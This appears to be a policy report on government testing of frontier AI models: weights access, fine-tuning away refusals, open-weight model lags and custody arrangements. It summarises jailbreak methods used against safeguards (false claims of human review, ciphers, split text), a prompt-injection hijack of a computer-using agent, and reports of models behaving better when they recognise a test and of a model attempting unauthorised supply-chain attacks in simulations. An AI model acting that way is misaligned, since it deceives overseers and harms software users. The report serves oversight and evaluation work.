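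The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, every version failed every simulated network attack. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from bad time management and clumsy tool use.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

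Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the web browser. A tester with a helpful-only version of the model and a browser could probably have found much of the same capability without any fine-tuning. The specialist training was still worthwhile because it showed how little such training added.

A government might also struggle to repeat the test with the weights alone, because OpenAI used the training software it uses for its own reasoning models. *TamperBench* (2026) should help a little, though it doesn't replace a frontier developer's training system. It collects many tampering attacks in one toolkit and measures both harmful behaviour and general ability afterwards.

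### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with ordinary users. Testers can sometimes see this recognition in the chain of thought, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Access to the activations gives testers another way to check.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a different style when it detected a test. When they altered its activations while it was running, the model went back to the style it used with ordinary users, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

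Anthropic did something similar with a commercial model and reported it in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). It found activation patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and reran some of the safety tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, which a tester who could only read the model's answers would have missed.

This is good evidence that access to the internals can change the result of a safety test on a frontier model, but altering activations can disturb a model in other ways, and some of the extra bad behaviour may be a side effect. Anthropic also did this work itself, and companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues note.

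### Breaking safeguards without the weights

Government testers found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, apparently without weights access. Both companies listed what they had supplied, and neither list includes the weights. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mainly concerns the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The special access went well beyond an ordinary subscription:

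| | OpenAI, for UK AISI's biosecurity tests | Anthropic, for CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions, and others ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Unreleased prototypes, with some protections and account bans switched off | Unreleased prototypes |
| View of the filters | The chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations | The filters' scores, in real time |
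| Information | Safeguard design and internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard design, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |

UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August. Some of the problems were in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. At Anthropic, the government testers found that a false claim of human review could get a request past an early filter. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that attack.

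The special settings made the testers' work much easier. By the end of the OpenAI tests, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off the bans. Testers could use Anthropic's filter scores to refine an attack after each attempt.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that access to a model's weights isn't always enough to find a security flaw. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that looked harmless because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent through text that the agent reads. The combined attack worked in about half of its attempts. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.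 OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A tester with only the weights couldn't have found it, because much of the fault was in the software around the model.

These reports come from the companies themselves, but NIST and UK AISI both referred readers to them. They don't show how many weaknesses the testers missed. No one gave a second group of testers the weights, or only ordinary user accounts, to measure how much the special access helped.

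### Cyber tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

In its 2026 cyber tests, UK AISI measured what new models could do as agents. One exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. The apparent improvement is uncertain, because two equally good versions would still show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

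UK AISI let Mythos Preview and some other models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and found that models kept getting further as it raised the limit. A tester with a tenth as many tokens would have underestimated the same model, and would have gained much more from extra computing than from seeing the weights.

UK AISI tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do without being asked. It reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can see this from the model's behaviour, without looking at its internals.

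The design of the test can matter as much as access to the model. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, also describes a different simulation in which Astra had 34 serious warning flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A tester who ran only that simulation could have concluded that Astra was the safer model.

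UK AISI says that, as a trusted partner, it can switch off developers' cyber filters to measure what a model can do without them. But in an incident report on a July test that went wrong, UK AISI pointed out that unfiltered models with open internet access don't reflect what the public gets. Such a test shows what might happen if the filters failed, but testers also have to attack the filters to find out how likely that is.

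### Which questions need the weights

None of these experiments compared testing with a copy of the weights to running the same tests on the developer's machines. They therefore support letting testers read or change a model's internals, but they don't show that the government must hold the model itself. No one has published a test of a frontier model in which two equally skilled teams had the same time and information but only one had access to the internals.

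Within those limits, access to the internals has clearly helped testers find out whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. It has also helped them check whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Fine-tuning is the direct way to estimate what an attacker could do with an open-weight or stolen model, although the gpt-oss study suggests that testing a helpful-only version can reveal much of this.

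Testers have not needed the weights to look for jailbreaks, faults in a finished product or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. They did need unfiltered versions of the models, detailed information about the safeguards, and plenty of time and computing power. They might have found more with the weights, but they found enough for developers to act on. The evidence on whether the weights help testers find hidden goals is mixed. The experiment by Marks and colleagues provided the weights and the training data together, so their effects can't be separated, and black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*.

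UK AISI's own requests fit this pattern fairly well. After about a year of testing, it asked in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* for a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, regular technical discussions and enough time, since its most thorough tests can take several weeks. It did not ask for the weights, but it asked for fine-tuning through an API, which would allow the kind of test that worked so well for Che and colleagues. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned fine-tuning access in its 2025 account of what it had supplied.

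## Testing open-weight models

UK AISI had to ask developers for versions of their models without safeguards, for fine-tuning and for enough time to test. With an open-weight model, a tester can download the files and arrange all of this without the developer. The tester must then also do work the developer would otherwise do, such as finding enough processors and checking that the model runs properly. The strongest models of 2026 are not available for download, so governments have the deepest access to models that are some months behind.

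### What a download gives the tester

An open-weight model's licence gives testers permissions they would otherwise have to negotiate with the developer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 under a modified MIT licence, which lets users alter and fine-tune the model, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A tester doesn't have to tell Moonshot about the test or its purpose.

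NNSA could also download a model, move it onto a cleared network, and test it there with secret questions without revealing them to any company.

The developer can't limit the number of queries, change the model during the test or withdraw it later. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) mentions the last of these as an advantage. A tester who keeps the files, software and settings can therefore repeat the test a year later. Individual answers may differ, because models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the overall results should be close.

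A developer's safety rules can also hinder legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, limits on closed models prevented Hugging Face's staff from using them to examine the malicious code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers, according to The Business Times' *随着美国在人工智能领域加大赌注，中国能否凭借开放权重模型赢得世界？* (2026).

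For open-weight models, fine-tuning is probably the most important test that the weights allow. Anyone can get these weights without stealing them, so the results show what anyone with enough skill and computing power could do from the day of release. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss was a test of this kind.

### Storage, download time and memory

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, another word for weights, and each takes up one byte. The files then come to 10¹² bytes, or about 1 TB. A byte is eight bits, so over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second the download takes

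8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. Over a 100-megabit office connection it would take about 22 hours.

Running the model is harder because the weights have to fit in the processors' memory for it to work at a useful speed. A server with eight 80 GB processors has only 640 GB of the 1,000 GB needed. Two such servers would be enough, as would one server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 processors, which have 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in all. The H200 server would have only 128 GB left for the intermediate data that the model keeps about the text it is processing. This data grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous conversations, so a long agent test may need another server.

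Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part.

Some downloads are already much larger than this example. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 8-bit form. At one byte each, that is 2.8 TB, which would take 37 minutes to download over the fast link and need five of the 80 GB servers.

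Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. For the trillion-parameter model that is 16 TB, or 200 of the 80 GB processors. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, so their memory requirements are much closer to those of running the model. A government can therefore be legally free to fine-tune a model but lack the hardware to fine-tune all its weights.

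### Checking the files and loading them safely

A tester can check a downloaded file by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and comparing it with the one on the hosting site. If the hashes differ, the file has changed. A match means the tester has the same file as the site, but someone could have broken into the developer's account and replaced both the file and the hash. To rule that out, the tester needs a digital signature from the developer and a reliable way to confirm that the signing key belongs to the developer.

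A model's name doesn't always reveal its origin. Rakuten AI 3.0 came out in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A tester who missed this might not check it for weaknesses already found in DeepSeek's model.

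Loading a model can put the tester's computer at risk. A malicious file in pickle, an older format, can run commands as soon as someone opens it. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K3.1 Pro in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and labels but no code. However, the loading instructions on the company's page include the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows Python code from the download to run. A careful tester would read that code, keep a fixed copy of it, and run the model on a machine with no connection to the internet or the office network.

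None of this rules out a backdoor that the developer put into the weights. The file would still be authentic and load normally, so testers would have to find the backdoor through the tests themselves.

### Running the model as the developer does

A faulty set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. Chat models need prompts in a particular format, with markers that separate the user's text from the reply, and some do better with the developer's recommended instructions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's scores on three sets of maths problems were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai. The prompt was only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

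Testers must also choose a numerical precision. Developers often round a model's weights from 16 bits to 8, which halves the memory the model needs but can make it slightly worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to give users that version. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions and a maths competition, to check that neither the rounding nor a configuration mistake had made the model much worse. The check is sensible, but short questions with short answers may not expose a fault that appears only when an agent uses tools for several hours.

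Agent scores are harder to reproduce because they depend on scaffolding, the software used to run the model as an agent. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the company ran Kimi K3 and two Claude models with Anthropic's coding software on one benchmark, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's. On another benchmark, it used its own software for Kimi K3. CAISI gives every model the same simple agent program and a fixed token budget. This makes the comparison fairer but may not show each model's best performance. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on a well-known software test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

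A tester who downloads a model usually gets little information about its training. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page, for an earlier Moonshot model, lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek has disclosed a little more. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it says it trained the base version of V3 on web pages and e-books, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. But testers can't use a description to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, so CAISI has built its own private tests.

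### How the governments ran their tests

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese open-weight models in September 2025, covering three from DeepSeek (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the companies' APIs, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026), and later GLM-5.2. UK AISI released its own study in July 2026, and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out the same month.

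| Open-weight models | Published by | How the testers ran them | Main comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST | Local copies of the weights | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Not stated | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, earlier DeepSeek models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Downloaded weights on CAISI's cloud servers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
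| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Downloaded weights on CAISI's cloud servers | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Not through the developers' own services | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | On a hosted model, before the weights came out | Leading US models, mostly unnamed |

CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. An API may have filters that the downloaded model lacks. CAISI's results therefore apply best to someone who runs the model independently, as an attacker probably would.

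### How far behind the open-weight models are

CAISI estimates the lag with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities (θ) and task difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for the date when a US model reached DeepSeek's level.

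How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails the leading models depends heavily on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models about two months older, whereas CAISI put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 90% on the graduate-level science questions, nearly matching the 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that few people outside the test's makers have seen. Some of the public questions may have been in V4 Pro's training data, or DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which the model did best. CAISI's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores.

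The formula also assumes that one kind of ability explains success on every task. A model that is nearly level in science but well behind in software doesn't fit that assumption well, so the single figure of eight months hides how much the gap varies between fields. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking were also uneven. The model scored 84% on the science questions, close to GPT-5's 87%, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which GPT-5 scored 74%.

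UK AISI tested only cyber ability. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at the same simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it used to test Mythos Preview. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

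This conclusion is somewhat generous to DeepSeek. In the simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it came out. That suggests a gap of more than seven months on this test. UK AISI reasonably gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, but two models are also little evidence that the gap has narrowed. On the other hand, UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on outside data and isn't limited to cyber, gives a similar range of four to eight months.

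A lag in months also doesn't show the size of the gap in ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the leading cyber models of February. But two months before its release, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had measured. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's tests on it, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. No one knows how long an open-weight model will take to match Mythos Preview, and the four-month figure doesn't predict it.

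Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a little. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The most serious result on the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best US models achieved it on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

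UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. How the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. In the same assessment, they scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on that benchmark, three points above CAISI's figure from earlier in the month. They didn't explain the change, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

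The open-weight models' lower prices make the lag more worrying for defenders. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt at the simulated attack would cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

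### Tests of safeguards, and the criticism of them

CAISI's first DeepSeek report attracted attention mainly for its security findings. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

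In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes AI models himself, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and objected that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He has a point about the political language, but CAISI measured how easily an outsider can misuse or trick the models, and a model can do badly on that without containing anything malicious. The report also had purposes beyond safety testing. The Action Plan asked CAISI to look for foreign influence, and CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

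In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left on the separate filters that protect the US models but ran GLM-5.2 without any, because someone who hosts it independently would have none by default. The tests fairly compare what ordinary users get, but they are a much weaker guide to what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether.

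CAISI acknowledges this and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. But it didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals, even though it had the weights and needed nobody's consent. This probably made little difference for cyberattacks, since the model never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. It matters more for biology, where CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. Both governments may have done more in private, but the work they have made public consists mainly of ordinary tests run on their own machines, without the kind of fine-tuning that makes having the weights so valuable.

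### Testing before release

All of these tests took place after the public could use the model, and in most cases after anyone could download it. The results can still help people defend their networks or decide which model to use, and the developer can take them into account in its next release. To influence the release of the model being tested, a tester needs access before the weights are published. At that stage, an open-weight model is no easier to get than a proprietary one, because the developer has to provide access.

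Some developers now offer a model as a hosted service before they publish its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, also 11 days later. Both gaps are well short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Until the weights are out, outsiders can run only tests that work through the hosted service, and those tests can't show what people will do with the weights.

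Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to avoid advancing what attackers could do. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The reduced model still did better than its predecessor. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check those figures when Moonshot published them.

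The obvious test is to fine-tune the model on hacking exercises and measure how quickly it regains the missing 9.5 points. Che and colleagues recovered supposedly removed biology knowledge in at most 16 training steps. Leaving data out of training may work better than trying to erase the knowledge later, because the model has less to recover. But Maier thinks K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3. If so, it may have kept whatever that base had learned. Anyone can run the test once the weights are public, but if a tester had run it in October and got a bad result, Moonshot could have kept the model on its own servers.

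A pre-release test of an open-weight model also has to allow for later improvements in attackers' methods. Attackers can work on the same weights for years with better scaffolding and training data, and the developer can't update the copies they hold. A result just below the threshold for dangerous capability is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model, whose developer can tighten the filters.

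Lending weights for testing before release should be commercially easier for a company that plans to publish them than for one that keeps its model proprietary. The weights would still need to be secure, because a leak would remove the option of not publishing. Trust may be the larger difficulty, because the strongest open-weight models in these evaluations come from Chinese companies, and the testers belong to governments that treat China as a rival. UK AISI and CAISI don't mention any loan of Kimi K3's weights. EU law puts duties on some open-weight developers, but a duty to assess a model doesn't require the developer to give it to a foreign government.

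### What carries over to proprietary models

If open-weight models lag proprietary ones by four to eight months, a thorough study of an open-weight model roughly describes the leading proprietary models of half a year ago on the tasks testers used to match them. The findings may not hold for anything else, because two models with the same score can differ in their training, their weaknesses and how they behave when they detect a test.

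Methods are what carries over best from testing open-weight models to testing proprietary ones. Testers can practise white-box techniques on an open-weight model, find out which ones work and have the software ready when a developer grants access to a stronger model. Some attacks also transfer directly, including early ones that researchers developed on open-weight models and then used against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Open-weight results can also be a sign of a general problem. If brief fine-tuning undoes a safeguard in several unrelated models, a developer that uses the same safeguard should have to show that its own model does not have the same weakness.

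Reassuring results from open-weight models are a poor guide to more capable models. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so a tester with its weights could study every activation and still learn little about how a model that succeeds in half the cases behaves. Testers also learn little about safeguards outside the model, such as account bans, because these aren't part of the download.

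A tester can partly check whether a white-box finding from an open-weight model also holds for a proprietary model by running the same black-box tests on both. If the models respond differently, the finding is a poor guide to the proprietary model. Similar responses make the finding worth following up, but they can come from different internal processes, so the tester still has to run the white-box test on the proprietary model to settle the question.

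## Ways to give a government tester a proprietary model

Anyone who wanted Kimi K3's weights only had to wait 11 days after its launch. The weights of a proprietary model stay secret, so a government and the developer have to agree where the model will run during a test and who will control the machines and keys that hold it. The usual word for that control is custody. There are four main arrangements:

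| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions and answers | Access the tester can have | Who else can end the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Developer | Tester and developer | Black-box and grey-box, or white-box if the developer builds a special interface | Developer |
| Testers at the developer's premises | Developer | Tester and developer | Up to white-box, plus company records and staff | Developer |
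| Shared or third-party environment | The host, perhaps with the developer keeping the keys | Tester, and anyone the parties let in | Up to white-box, if the developer's software allows it | Host, and the developer if it keeps the keys |
| Weight transfer to a government facility | Government | Tester, and anyone the government tells | All levels | The developer has only its rights under the contract |

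API access is usually the quickest option because the developer already has the model running. It can also include much more than customers get. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its agent software and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR is a private evaluator, but a government could ask for the same package. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

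When a tester uses a model on the developer's servers, the servers normally have to read each prompt to answer it, so prompts cannot include Restricted Data. The developer can also end the test by closing the tester's account.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers at the developer's premises can look at company records and question the people who trained the model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge on 12 September. Later that month, executives from both companies and from Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

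Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. When Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, it had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

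OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training snapshots, training data, test results, monitoring records, researchers |
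| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Snapshots from the run, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix problems | The models' internals |

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire now seems to have done so, although its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

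thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of an employee's access. Apollo's team of six has four months and Transluce has six weeks. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well, though they are also in dispute with it. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so access may still widen.

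The evaluators' freedom to publish varies too. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

All the evaluators that the two companies have named are private firms or non-profits. Government staff could work on site in the same way and might learn a lot from it in unclassified tests, but it would be a poor fit for nuclear tests. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams to protect trade secrets. An NNSA scientist couldn't ask about weapon design in front of an observer without clearance, or on the company's ordinary computers.

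### NNSA's tests of Claude

A developer can install its model in a data centre run by a third party. Some cloud companies have separate data centres that the government has cleared for classified work. Cleared testers can question the model there without the developer's uncleared staff seeing the questions or answers.

NNSA began testing Claude for safety in April 2024. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which suggests that Claude ran in Amazon's cloud and not on NNSA's own computers. In its account, Anthropic mentions only a "secure environment" and doesn't say who held the weights. As of November 2024, NNSA was due to continue testing until February 2025, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had come out in June 2024, so the results came too late to affect its release.

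To improve the safeguards, NNSA and Anthropic first had to find a way to share information. NNSA couldn't reveal secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used the list to build its nuclear classifier. Anthropic then generated a larger set of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them, and sent the results to NNSA to check. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300.

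The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since all the errors were on harmful prompts, those must have made up about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still flag none of 80 about one time in twenty, so the perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

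On real traffic, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic recognised the mistake after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic has not published error rates for real traffic, but the exchange put some of NNSA's knowledge into a commercial safeguard without giving the company the secrets behind it.

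### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented transfer of proprietary weights to a government facility was for use, not testing. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on a classified network.

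The laboratory says only that Venado moved to that network "earlier this year", while Vox says it moved in August, after scientists had used the model for a wide range of other research. If Vox is right, the laboratory installed the model first and then moved the whole computer. That would have avoided bringing new software onto a network that already held many secrets, but moving a computer isn't practical for every new model. The move also cut off several research projects that had been using Venado.

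Venado's classified work includes studying how plutonium ages. In its announcement, the laboratory also lists "effective guardrails against biological threats", which is closer to safety work, but doesn't mention testing o3 for dangerous abilities. The safety testers got o3 separately. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given CAISI and UK AISI early access to versions of the model. CAISI used them for cyber and biological tests. OpenAI didn't describe this as a transfer of weights, so the government seems to have obtained custody of o3 for research but not for safety testing.

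### Preparing and moving the weights

NSM-25 called for transfer tooling but didn't set out the steps, and the accounts of Venado give only a few. The rest follow fairly directly from what a model needs to run and how isolated networks work.

The developer and the testers first choose a version. In the weeks before a release, the developer may have several candidates, as well as a helpful-only model. Delivering the candidate most likely to be released together with the helpful-only model makes sense, because a second delivery would repeat much of the work. The Venado agreement left the choice of model open, which allowed OpenAI to deliver o3 instead of o1.

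Next, the developer packs everything the model needs, since nobody can download a missing file on an isolated network. Besides the weights, the package has to include:

- the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and back
- the serving code, which loads the weights onto the chips and handles requests
- the exact versions of any other software that this code uses
- the recommended settings and prompt format
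- the agent software, and the filters if the testers want to try those too.

The serving code may be nearly as sensitive as the weights, because it can reveal how the developer designed the model and made it run efficiently. An isolated network also prevents agents from searching the web or installing software, so the testers need stored copies of the pages and programs an agent might use. Wallace and colleagues found that web browsing accounted for part of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores, so a test without a browser could make a model look safer than it is.

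The developer then encrypts the package, records its hash and loads it onto drives. It should send the decryption key separately, so that anyone who steals the drives can't read them. The drives for even a very large model fit in a briefcase, and a courier can deliver them within a day or so.

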